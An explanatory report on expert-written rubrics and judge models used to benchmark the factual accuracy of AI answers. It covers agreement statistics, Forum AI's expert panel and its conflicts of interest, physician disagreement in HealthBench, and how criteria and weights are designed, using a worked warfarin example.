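# Expert-designed benchmarks for the factual accuracy of AI answers: rubrics, judge models and their validity

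## What these benchmarks measure and how they work

In expert-designed benchmarks, professionals in fields such as medicine, law or journalism set out what a good answer from an AI system contains. The systems answer in free text, often at length. A second AI model, called the judge model, usually grades each answer against each of the experts' criteria, producing thousands of verdicts in total.

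A benchmark pairs a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Stanford HAI's policy brief *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024) adds that a community of researchers must adopt the test as a shared way of comparing methods. The tasks are meant to measure something that can't be observed directly, such as skill at reasoning or knowledge of medicine. GSM8K, for example, uses grade-school math word problems to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It is scored by exact matching, in which a program checks whether the model's final answer is identical to the stored one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses this example in its review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Of those benchmarks, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, and 40.7% used nothing else. A judge model did at least part of the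 scoring in 17.1%.

### Why matching fails on long answers

Some questions have one right answer that a program can look for, such as the year the Lisbon Treaty entered into force (2009). Others can be answered well in many ways, such as whether a patient can take two drugs together, whether a contract clause would hold up in court, or who broke a ceasefire. A good answer might run to a hundred words or six hundred, use lay or technical terms, and open with the conclusion or work towards it. On the contract question, two competent lawyers might reach opposite conclusions and both deserve full marks. Nagl, in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), calls free prose "open-text" when no answer key can list every acceptable version. This report uses the term "open-ended answer".

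Test designers could avoid the problem by using only multiple-choice questions. However, *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) relays an argument by OpenAI researchers that such tests reward models for guessing when they should decline to answer. The format also seems to measure a different skill. Nagl cites an experiment in which law students working with GPT-4 gained 29 percentile points on multiple-choice questions but nothing on essays.

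### One question from start to finish

Suppose a medical benchmark contains this invented question: "My mother takes warfarin. Her doctor has just prescribed co-trimoxazole for a bladder infection. Can she take both?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, and co-trimoxazole, a common antibiotic, strengthens that effect, so the mother could bleed. Neither "yes" nor "no" is a safe reply. Doctors sometimes prescribe the two together, but they then monitor the patient's blood closely.

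A group of physicians writes the question's rubric, which is a set of criteria with points attached. Each criterion is one requirement that a grader can check. The physicians give the most points to the criteria that matter most for the patient.

The model under test replies that the two drugs interact and make bleeding more likely, that the mother should ring her doctor or pharmacist before the first tablet, and that black stools or unexplained bruises need urgent help. It does not mention a blood test. The judge model receives the question, the reply, the criteria and grading instructions, and marks each criterion as met or not met.

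| Criterion | Points | Judge's verdict | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the antibiotic strengthens warfarin and raises the risk of bleeding | 5 | Met | 5 |
| Advises asking the doctor or pharmacist before the first dose | 4 | Met | 4 |
| Says that she needs a clotting test within days of starting | 3 | Not met | 0 |
| Names at least two warning signs of bleeding | 2 | Met | 2 |

The reply earns 11 of 14 points, or 79%. A program repeats the procedure for every question and averages the results into one score per model. Real benchmarks calculate scores in different ways, and some deduct points for harmful advice.

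Crediting "black stools" in the last row requires the medical knowledge that they can be a sign of bleeding in the gut. A judge model can apply that knowledge, while a search for the word "bleeding" would miss the connection. A judge model that lacked it would have marked a good answer down.

Rubrics in actual use are longer than this one. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, has 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints for each task. Applying such lists by hand takes experts a long time. In *EuroExec*, a test of six leading models on 413 European business problems by Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), experts graded every answer. One question, with six answers to read, took around five hours, and the whole exercise took more than 4,000 hours. Arnal and colleagues concede that adding newer models becomes harder over time, because they lose access to the experts who did the first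 round. A judge model can grade newer models against the same criteria in an afternoon.

### From word overlap to rubrics

Before they used judge models, researchers scored translations and summaries with programs that count shared words. Wording varies in these tasks, but a good example exists for comparison. BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004) both compare a system's text with a reference answer that an expert has written or approved. ROUGE has several versions. ROUGE-1 counts single words in common, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words in common, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

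The warfarin question illustrates this weakness. Suppose the reference answer is a crude one, "Co-trimoxazole is not safe with warfarin". The answer "Co-trimoxazole is safe with warfarin" could put someone in hospital, but it scores about .91 out of 1 on ROUGE-1 because it contains five of the reference's six words and no others. "This antibiotic can make her bleed" warns of the danger but scores zero because it shares no words with the reference.

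Shukla, Bhattacharya and colleagues, in *Legal Case Document Summarization* (2022), measured how much this matters on real texts. Three law experts rated 35 summaries of court judgments, produced by seven programs from five documents, on a scale from 0 to 5. Shukla and colleagues then correlated the experts' overall ratings with the automatic scores. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The correlation was .212 for ROUGE-1, .208 for ROUGE-2 and .132 for ROUGE-L. It was lower still, at .067, for BERTScore, a later method that compares numerical representations of the words and so can recognise synonyms.

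The sample is tiny, and the experts' ratings correlated with one another at only .525, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the ranking of the programs is more informative. The experts gave the highest average rating, 3.9, to DSDR, a simple method that copies sentences from the judgment. They gave 2.8 to BART-MCS, a model trained on legal summaries, even though it had the higher ROUGE-L score on the benchmark's 100 test documents (.330 against .270).

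*EuroExec* supports the same conclusion with current models and different material. On 32 questions for which experts had also written reference answers, the correlation with the experts' rubric scores was .27 for BLEU and .37 for ROUGE. Both metrics therefore give some information about how experts would score the answers, but not enough to rank the models. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 all had a ROUGE score of 0.41, but the experts scored them 3.78, 3.57 and 3.30 out of 5. ROUGE separated only the weakest of the six models from the rest. Nagl mentions a worse case from legal research, in which the model with the highest ROUGE score also had the highest rate of unsupported citations.

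In 2003 the question-answering track of TREC, a long-running series of search-technology evaluations, adopted a method similar to the modern rubric, based on "information nuggets". As *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) describes it, an assessor lists the facts that an answer might contain, each small enough for a yes-or-no decision, and marks those that a good answer must include. The assessor then reads every system's answer and records which nuggets it contains. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), this checking took so much labour that few adopted the method. Language models removed that obstacle, and in *The Great Nugget Recall* a model checks the answers for nuggets.

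The word "rubric" comes from schools. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces its path into AI testing. Until about 2023, most graders, human or machine, gave each answer one overall verdict. Graders then began to score separate qualities, and later to use lists of yes-or-no criteria like the one in the warfarin example. In law, Nagl writes, benchmarks and teaching tools have converged since 2025 on a rubric that an expert writes for each task and a judge model applies.

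### Putting a number on agreement

A judge model's verdicts are useful only if they resemble those experts would have given. The usual check is to have experts grade a sample of the same answers. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, recommends this check for all automated scoring. Several statistics can then summarise how closely the two sets of verdicts match.

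Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (2025), work through a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. They agree that 6 traces are abnormal and 11 are normal, and disagree on the other 3. The same agreement calculation applies when a physician and a judge model give verdicts of "met" or "not met".

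Raw agreement is the share of cases with identical verdicts: 17 of 20, or .85. Some of that would have come about by luck. The first obstetrician calls 30% of traces abnormal and the second 45%, so if each handed out verdicts at random at those rates, both would say "abnormal" in .30 × .45 of the cases and "normal" in .70 × .55. Together that makes .52. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

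$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.69$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Macro-F1 deals with a related problem, which is that agreement on a common verdict can hide disagreement on a rare one. For each verdict, the F1 score is twice the number of cases in which both graders gave it, divided by the first grader's count of that verdict plus the second's. For "abnormal" that is 12/15, or .80, and for "normal" 22/25, or .88. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, .84, and gives each verdict equal weight however often it occurs.

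Raw agreement, kappa and macro-F1 are fairly close in this example, but they differ more when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose physicians mark 90 of 100 criteria as met, and a judge model marks all 100 as met. Its raw agreement with the physicians is .90, but its kappa is 0 and its macro-F1 is about .47, because it never identifies an unmet criterion.

Even a macro-F1 score is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports one for Gemma-4-31B as a judge on HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, where physicians had labelled whether answers met certain criteria. The model scored .698, slightly above the .672 that the physicians scored when measured against one another in the same way.

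When graders give points on a scale instead of yes-or-no verdicts, researchers often report the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. The rest comes from the graders and from random error. When 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide in 1968, the figure for a single professor was .58, so a little over half of the variation came from differences between the essays. Ordinary correlation can miss consistent errors in grading. As Nagl points out, a grader who sets every mark three points too high can still have a perfect correlation with the correct marks. This error doesn't affect a ranking, but it can badly distort which answers pass. How much these figures show about a judge model depends on how the testers selected the sample and which experts they compared the model with.

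### Facts, sources and balance

A benchmark has construct validity if its score measures the quality it is supposed to measure. A benchmark can mislead even when the judge model matches the experts on every criterion, because the criteria may miss what matters. For example, if the warfarin rubric gave points for a friendly tone and a tidy layout, a high score would be weak evidence of medical accuracy. Of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered any evidence on construct validity. According to the International Network, designers who decide to use machine grading tend to drift towards qualities that a machine can score easily.

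Factual accuracy is hard to measure because the term covers several qualities. If asked who broke a ceasefire, an AI could get the facts wrong by dating the first shelling to the wrong day. A second answer could give the right day but link to a news report that never mentions the shelling. That answer lacks citation support, which requires the cited page to contain what the answer claims. A third could have correct dates and sound links but lack balance because it gives only one government's account and omits the other side's accusation and what the monitors found.

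Graders need different materials to catch each kind of failure. A reliable record of events is enough to catch a wrong date. To catch a bad citation, a person or program has to open the cited page and read it. A one-sided account is harder to catch because the fault is in what it leaves out, so checking each sentence won't reveal it. The grader needs to know beforehand what a fair answer would include, which an expert can write into a rubric.

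*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) describes DRACO, a set of rubrics for research answers with separate criteria for factual accuracy, breadth and depth, presentation, and citation quality. DRACO has no separate criterion for balance; breadth is the closest. CJR's list of open questions about chatbots is better suited to news. It covers whether they represent reporting accurately, cite it correctly and supply enough context. Bean and colleagues advise scoring such components separately. With a single total, an answer to the ceasefire question that leaves out one side of the war can earn the same mark as a fair one that gets a date wrong.

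## Who the experts are and how far they agree

Benchmark designers differ widely in whom they ask to decide what a fair answer would include. For *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024), researchers recruited people aged 22 to 32 with a degree in the relevant field through Prolific, an online recruitment platform. After a pilot of ten samples, they kept three people in each of seven fields. HealthBench drew on 262 physicians, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). Forum AI, a New York company that tests chatbots on news and politics, recruits former cabinet secretaries.

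Entrance tests also affect who is on a panel. For *LFQA-E* (2024), a benchmark of methods for grading long answers, researchers hired ten people who had a relevant background or had taken relevant courses. Each had to reach 90% consistency on a trial set of 35 items that the researchers had already graded before starting work. Such a test excludes careless graders, but also careful ones whose judgments differ from the researchers'. Any agreement among the remaining graders is therefore partly a result of the test.

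### Forum AI's case for prominent experts

Campbell Brown, a former CNN anchor who later ran news partnerships at Meta, launched Forum AI in October 2025 with Robbie Goldfarb, who had worked on AI trust and safety at Meta. At the time, Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* reported that the company's network had more than 500 experts. The best known included Larry Summers, a Democratic former Treasury secretary, Kevin McCarthy, a Republican former House speaker, the historian Niall Ferguson and the CNN host Fareed Zakaria. TheWrap's *Ex-Meta Executive, CNN Anchor Campbell Brown Launches Forum AI* also lists the commentator Scott Jennings, the physician Jordan Shlain, and the politicians Iván Duque Márquez of Colombia and Vuk Jeremić of Serbia. By May 2026 the former secretary of state Antony Blinken and the former White House cybersecurity official Anne Neuberger had joined the geopolitics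 panel, according to a TechCrunch article that PoweredbyAI republished as *Who decides what AI tells you?* (2026).

The experts help to define what a good answer contains, and the company trains judge models to apply their standards to thousands of answers. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* sets out four principles for choosing them:

- Experts may hold partisan views, but they must be able to present the competing positions on a disputed question fairly.
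- They must have public reputations. Forum AI uses no anonymous raters, on the theory that people who have spent decades building a name won't risk it by giving in to pressure.
- As a group, they should reason better than current AI systems about hard political questions. Forum AI calls this "probably our most ambitious claim" and bases it on the experts' judgement, since the models may know more facts.
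- They should come from different professions. On a disputed military strike, for example, a former policymaker can interpret official statements, an investigative journalist can separate first-hand reporting from recycled claims, and an academic can supply the history.

Forum AI also argues against three cheaper ways of testing. When AI companies test their own models, they choose the test, decide which failures matter and control which results the public sees. Forum AI accepts that such tests help developers notice when a new version has got worse, but says they can't show whether a model deserves trust. Crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, can tell whether an answer is coherent, but most can't tell whether an answer about Iran's nuclear negotiations gives each side's best arguments. Forum AI thinks automated benchmarks handle settled facts well but do worse when an answer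 has to weigh uncertain evidence. Its own grading is automated too, so this last argument helps the company only if its judge models follow the experts.

### Reputation, party and money

A public reputation is weak evidence that someone grades accurately. A politician becomes speaker of the House by winning colleagues' votes, and a television host succeeds by attracting an audience, but neither achievement shows that a person can spot a wrong casualty figure. *How We Pick the Right Experts* argues that the panel has superior judgement but cites no experiment that compares the panel with AI systems. Concern for their reputations also restrains graders only if outsiders can see who gave which verdict. Forum AI's benchmark scores come from judge models that imitate a consensus, so a bad verdict may not damage any individual's reputation.

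Reputations also change for reasons unrelated to grading. In November 2025, weeks after the launch, Summers said he would step back from public commitments after newly released emails showed his friendly relationship with Jeffrey Epstein (Associated Press, 2025, *Larry Summers to step back from public commitments*). His understanding of inflation had not changed, but his name no longer gave a benchmark the same credibility.

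The panel includes members of opposing parties, Blinken and McCarthy, but both held high office in Washington. They might agree that an answer about American sanctions is fair when a reader in Tehran, or an American who distrusts both parties, would find it one-sided. Former officials may also have to judge accounts of their own decisions, and none of the four principles covers when an expert should stand aside.

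Forum AI agrees that no human is truly neutral. It says it wants a diverse panel, but that counting members from each side can distract from finding independent thinkers. Forum AI's *Expert-in-the-Loop* adds that opinions vary widely within the conservative movement alone. These are reasonable replies to anyone who wants equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. But they don't address assumptions that the whole panel shares, and the company still decides who counts as an independent thinker.

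Axios reports that Forum AI charges a monthly fee for evaluations and offers AI companies data for training their models. A bad grade could create demand for that data, and Forum AI has a reason to be lenient with developers that already pay for its services. Perplexity's venture fund invested in Forum AI's first funding round, and Perplexity's chatbot is not among the four graded in *Introducing NewsBench*, Forum AI's announcement of its news benchmark. Some of the experts also own shares in Forum AI. These financial interests give readers good reason to ask for the underlying data, though they don't prove that any grade is wrong.

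Forum AI's closest reply is *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts*, which makes independence the first requirement of credible evaluation and defines it as institutional separation from the AI companies under test and from government agencies. Forum AI is a separate institution, but it looks to AI companies for revenue, and the post does not discuss fees or investors. Brown has publicly criticized the alternative, self-evaluation. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) quotes her as saying that AI companies are "essentially grading their own homework". Anthropic, whose chatbot did poorly on factual accuracy, responded that it would welcome a chance to review the data. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about independence across the whole field of outside evaluators, so Forum AI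 is not unusual in this respect.

### What experts notice that crowd workers miss

Other research gives some support to Forum AI's low opinion of crowd grading. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 people through the freelancing site Upwork. Each had at least a bachelor's degree and practical experience in one of seven fields: biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, technology or history. For each question, taken from Reddit, they picked the better of two answers and wrote a paragraph explaining their choice. In some pairs both answers came from people, and in others one came from GPT-3. Each of the 260 judgements took 15 to 30 minutes and cost $3.25, for a total of $845.

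Xu and colleagues then compared 50 of these explanations with 50 by crowd workers who had graded answers from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowd workers 20 times. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowd workers'. Both groups cared equally about whether an answer was easy to follow. The crowd workers much more often based their choice on conciseness or specific detail, which a reader can judge without knowing the subject.

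Two of the experts' comments show how subject knowledge helped. One expert faulted an answer about blood clots for misdescribing blood thinners, which can't break down clots. Another compared two explanations of baldness and preferred the one that covered both hormones and environment, but noted that both had left out genetics. A grader who has only the answers and a few retrieved documents could easily miss that omission.

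The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Xu and colleagues acknowledge. The two groups graded different questions, with answers from different models. The experts' comments were also about three times as long, which gave them more room to mention accuracy. Length can't explain every difference, though, because the crowd workers mentioned conciseness and specificity more often than the experts did, despite writing less. Yixiao Song makes a stronger claim in later doctoral work, *Advancing AI Factuality via Comprehensive Evaluation*, writing that crowd workers often miss factual errors that experts "reliably identify". The 2023 counts can't show how many errors each group would have caught in the same answers, because they record only what each group chose to mention.

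*LongEval* (2023) tested this more directly by having people look for errors that researchers had planted in summaries. Workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, all with good approval ratings, got 62% of the yes-or-no decisions right, while freelancers with professional writing experience got 90%. Agreement among the crowd workers was .15 on Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa that can handle more than two graders. Among the freelancers, it was .71. The freelancers weren't specialists in the summaries' subject matter, so their advantage probably came from careful reading.

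Whether a benchmark needs experts depends on the criterion, though Brown told TechCrunch that for Forum AI's kind of work, "Smart generalists aren't going to cut it." In *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations* (Vincent, Shi and Fang, 2026), trained students labelled the sources in 43 news articles under a fixed five-part scheme, and their reliability scores exceeded .88. A benchmark could sensibly have trained students identify sources and reserve its former diplomats for judging whether an answer describes a negotiation fairly.

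### How much experts disagree

Experts in the same field can disagree about which answer is better. In Xu and colleagues' study, agreement between experts (Fleiss' kappa) was .40 in economics, .50 in physics, .52 in biology and .65 in history. The other three fields had only one expert each, so agreement couldn't be measured. Xu and colleagues don't treat the disagreement as a mistake. One economist may prefer a complete answer and another a clear one, and asking which answer is better overall forces them to weigh one quality against the other.

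Separate yes-or-no criteria remove some of that trade-off, but much disagreement remains. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 HealthBench physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. Most cases had two graders, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. Overall, 77% of verdicts were "met", and two physicians choosing "met" at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. Correcting for chance agreement gives a kappa of roughly .36.

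Strict or lenient individuals explain little of the disagreement. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Missing information mattered more. When a question left out relevant context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times those for a question with no such uncertainty. The odds were no higher for questions on which medical knowledge itself is uncertain. In the warfarin example, one physician might assume that the mother already has regular blood tests while another assumes that she doesn't, and so they could disagree about whether the reply is safe. A benchmark designer can fix that by adding a sentence to the question, although such gaps explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

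Nagl reports larger differences in law, where grades affect careers. Fifteen or sixteen graders marked each of 15 scripts from a German mock exam. They had a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. On a scale that runs to 18, the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average. This gap grows with the number of graders, so the risk to a student who has only one is smaller than the figure suggests. If the grades follow a bell curve, two graders picked at random would typically differ by about 2 points.

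Graders seem to agree more when their instructions are clearer. In a different German mock exam, the spread was 5.25 points among correctors without a point scheme and 2.94 among those with one. Agreement among three examiners of Thai bar essays was .36 on Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic that corrects for chance, but .75 where the grading regulation was explicit.

### Why an average is more reliable

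Averaging can produce a stable grade from graders who disagree. Among the 17 American law professors from the last section, a single professor's grade had a reliability of .58, while the average of all 17 grades had a reliability of .96. The average was more reliable because one professor's generosity towards an essay tended to offset another's severity.

The improvement is easy to calculate. Averaging leaves the .58 that reflects real differences between the essays unchanged. If the professors err independently, it divides the other .42 by the number of graders. For $k$ graders, each with reliability $r$, the reliability of the average is

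$$r_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k}$$

With 17 professors this gives .58 / (.58 + .42/17), or .96, which matches the reported figure. The formula gives .81 for three professors and .87 for five, so most of the gain comes from the first few. A benchmark with a limited budget may therefore do better to get three professors' opinions on each of many answers than 17 on each of a few.

The formula depends on the errors being independent. If all 17 professors had learned the same outdated rule, their average would be very reliable but still wrong. On a panel of former Washington officials, averaging can offset a Democrat's bias with a Republican's, but it can't remove a view they share.

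### Turning split verdicts into one standard

A benchmark usually needs a single expert verdict to compare with the judge model's. Suppose five experts grade an answer about the broken ceasefire out of 10, with a pass mark of 6, and give it 9, 8, 8, 3 and 2. The two experts who gave the low grades object that the answer leaves out the monitors' findings. Designers could handle this disagreement in several ways.

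| Method | Result | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Pass, by 3 to 2 | The narrow margin and the minority's objection |
| Mean | 6 out of 10 | The split, since five grades of 6 would look identical |
| Discussion to consensus | Whatever grade the five settle on | The experts' separate first opinions |
| Dropping disputed items | No grade | The answer itself |
| Keeping the spread | 9, 8, 8, 3, 2 | The single verdict that a simple ranking needs |

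Majority voting suits yes-or-no criteria when most of the disagreement comes from slips. It needs at least three graders, but most HealthBench cases had two, so there is no majority when they disagree. Majority voting can also penalize a good answer. According to Nagl, German examination law forbids examiners from marking a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong, even if they prefer another. A benchmark that follows the majority doesn't protect such answers, and judge models may favor the majority view too.

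The mean makes good use of every grade when experts are estimating the same thing with some error, but that isn't the case in the ceasefire example. Three experts think the answer is good, two think it has a serious omission, and none thinks it deserves the mean grade of 6.

Discussion can correct mistakes, such as when two experts have overlooked a sentence, but it can also produce agreement for bad reasons. Nagl cites research showing that graders move towards a grade they have already seen, and experts may hesitate to contradict a former secretary of state in a meeting. Designers can reduce this risk by collecting written verdicts before the discussion and keeping them afterwards. High-stakes exams use a similar safeguard, in which two examiners grade independently and the exam board adjudicates if they differ.

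Dropping disputed items makes a benchmark look more reliable than it is. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. This pattern is partly true by definition, because they measured an answer's quality by the same physicians' votes, but a weaker version remained when they left out the vote in question. They also cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' agreement was 75.3% overall and 48% on borderline abnormal cells. A benchmark without borderline cases would mostly test whether a judge model can recognise clearly good and clearly bad answers. It would also be worse at separating two strong chatbots, whose answers are more likely to differ in small ways.

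Keeping the spread of expert votes preserves the most information. A designer could record that 60% of experts would pass the ceasefire answer, then check whether a judge model's confidence is close to that figure. This takes more graders, because with two experts the share can only be 0, 50 or 100%. It also counts a careless misreading the same as a considered opinion, so someone still has to check the reasons for the votes.

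Forum AI combines several of these methods. When its experts disagree, the company revises the criteria with them and retests until their verdicts are consistent. It then aims for its judge models to match the "central tendency of expert judgment", but concedes that on some questions the result will be one of several defensible positions. The hardest cases go to its bipartisan panel and the company's leadership, so the people who sell the evaluations help decide some of the most disputed verdicts.

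## How experts turn their judgement into a rubric

Experts who agree on a standard still have to write it down so that a judge model can apply it to answers the experts will never read. Recent benchmark teams follow much the same steps. They collect realistic questions, ask experts what a good answer to each one contains, divide the experts' replies into criteria that a grader can check one at a time, and assign points to each criterion. Then they test the rubric on real answers and revise it.

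### Collecting realistic questions

Designers often start from records of real work. *ICBCBench* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial research reports, began with 6,376 requests that people had typed into research tools inside financial institutions. Many were unsuitable as test questions, so the team picked about 100 and used GPT-5.4 to turn each into a concrete assignment with background, constraints and a required structure. The team derived another 100 assignments from financial reports, and experts added 18 of their own. At least three specialists reviewed each of the 218 candidates, and 40 made it into the benchmark.

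Tidying up a question can remove what makes it hard. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately kept the 850 questions on Chinese law in *PLAWBENCH* messy, adapting them from court judgments, consultation records and law firms' cases. The clients in these questions leave out facts that hurt their case, make unreasonable demands, and say they were "defrauded" when the correct legal term is something else. In the consultation tasks, the criteria list the missing facts, and a model earns points by asking about them.

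The choice of questions also affects what a score means. In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations about patient consultations, medical documentation and research, for which physicians wrote the rubrics. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the conversations came from doctors who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest ones by a factor of 3.5. This selection helps separate strong models, but it makes the score a poor guide to how often a chatbot fails to help clinicians in ordinary use.

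Physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 on the benchmark, while GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's product for clinicians, scored 59.0. The model may have given better medical advice, but the physicians may also have lost credit by leaving out points that seem obvious to a colleague. The Decoder points out that OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it.

### From an opinion to a list of criteria

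A physician might say that a good answer to the warfarin question "should explain the interaction and get her blood checked soon." A grader can't give a clear verdict on that, because an answer might do only one of these things, and two graders could disagree about what counts as soon. The physician has to turn the remark into separate criteria, such as "States that the antibiotic strengthens warfarin" and "Says that she needs a clotting test within days of starting". Chen and colleagues call such criteria atomic, because the grader decides only whether the answer does something, not how well.

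Shi and colleagues give an example of how much such a list can change a score. The question concerned a couple who had divorced on paper, continued living together and come into lottery winnings. A judge model gave one answer 76.5 points out of 80 without a rubric, but only 49 with the experts' rubric. The answer's conclusion was right and earned full marks, but it didn't explain why the couple divorced (they wanted to keep their public housing and still qualify to buy a flat), skipped part of the analysis and left out a relevant statute. The example shows that a judge model without a rubric can miss weak reasoning when the conclusion is correct, but a single example picked by the designers can't show how often this happens.

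Experts also have to write down things they normally take for granted. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates explicit requirements, which the question states, from implicit ones, which a well-informed person would expect anyway. For instance, an answer about how a treatment works should also cover its side effects. The benchmark tests AI agents that search the web and write long reports, and 45 to 50% of the agents' failures were either missed implicit requirements or failures to combine information from several sources.

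Three people worked on each of the 101 questions in that benchmark. One drafted the question and its criteria, another sent back comments until both were satisfied, and a third made an independent final check. They wrote 2,593 criteria, or about 26 per question. The work took more than 2,800 hours, or roughly 28 per question. But these people were not specialists in the way HealthBench's physicians are. Sharma and colleagues define an expert as someone with a strong background in science or engineering who is skilled at designing and evaluating tasks, and let each person choose familiar topics.

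Shi and colleagues recruited 39 practising lawyers and doctoral students, all of whom had passed China's national legal qualification exam. Each of the 850 questions took about three hours to prepare, on average. The experts first agreed on a framework for each type of task and then adapted it to each case, which produced about 12,500 criteria. Seventeen senior members led the checking.

Small changes in wording affect how consistently graders apply a criterion. Sharma and colleagues added a few examples in brackets to each criterion, such as the name of a study or policy that would satisfy it. Agreement between a judge model and the human graders, measured by macro-F1, rose by .01 to .03. When a language model expanded and rephrased the criteria instead, agreement fell by about .20. Sharma and colleagues think the rewriting shifted the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. If the human graders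 used the original wording, part of the drop would reflect that they and the judge model were applying different criteria.

### Points and penalties

A rubric also has to record how much each criterion matters. Sharma and colleagues give each one a weight from −5 to +5. Criteria weighted ±4 or ±5 are mandatory. An answer is inadequate if it misses a criterion weighted +4 or +5, and harmful or invalid if it makes an error weighted −4 or −5. Weights from −3 to +3 are for useful extras and lesser faults.

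The score is the number of points earned divided by the number available:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Only positive weights count towards the points available. A perfect answer therefore scores 1, and an answer with enough penalties can score below 0.

Suppose the physicians add a penalty to the warfarin rubric for telling the mother to stop taking the drug without medical advice, because stopping suddenly could let a dangerous clot form. A second model gives the same good advice as the earlier reply but adds, "She should stop the warfarin today."

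| Criterion | Points | Judge's verdict | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the antibiotic strengthens warfarin and raises the risk of bleeding | 5 | Met | 5 |
| Advises asking the doctor or pharmacist before the first dose | 4 | Met | 4 |
| Says that she needs a clotting test within days of starting | 3 | Not met | 0 |
| Names at least two warning signs of bleeding | 2 | Met | 2 |
| Tells her to stop warfarin without medical advice | −5 | Met | −5 |

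The reply earns 6 of 14 points, or 43%, instead of the 79% it would have scored without the error. For the last criterion, "met" means that the reply contains the error, so the instructions to the judge model have to make this clear.

The weights are open to dispute. A physician could reasonably argue that the clotting test deserves 5 points and the warning signs 1. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival medical benchmark, criticises HealthBench because its writers set priorities without giving a transparent rationale. *GAPS* instead generates criteria automatically from clinical guidelines, using GRADE, a system for rating the strength of medical evidence, so each criterion has a source that others can check. This method works only where authoritative guidelines exist, and there are none for describing a broken ceasefire.

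The number of criteria on a subject affects how much that subject counts towards the score, even if nobody intended it to. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that collects and reruns medical benchmarks, classified 2,331 rubric criteria and checkpoints by what they assess. Medical accuracy accounted for 52%, completeness for 13%, usefulness for clinical action for 12% and safety for 9%. If every criterion carried the same points, accuracy would count more than five times as much as safety. Designers can check for this by adding up the points for each subject before they use the rubric.

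Some benchmarks fix the total number of points in a rubric. Li and colleagues divide 100 points among four to six broad qualities and 12 to 16 narrower ones. The rubric score makes up 80% of a report's final mark, with 10% for whether the cited pages support its statements and 10% for the quality of its sources. If none of the cited pages support the report's statements, it directly loses at most 10% of the final mark, which seems lenient for financial research.

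A long answer has more chances to meet positive criteria than a short one. Sharma and colleagues found a modest correlation between length and score (about .24 to .28) for two of the three agents they tested, and they attribute most of it to the extra information in longer reports. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length, which should make it harder for a chatbot to gain points by listing every drug interaction it can. The adjustment could also penalise a long answer to a question that needs one. *InclusionMed* breaks down HealthBench Professional results by type of criterion, using the share of weighted criteria met without this adjustment, so readers can't compare those figures directly with the benchmark's scores.

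### Trying the rubric on real answers

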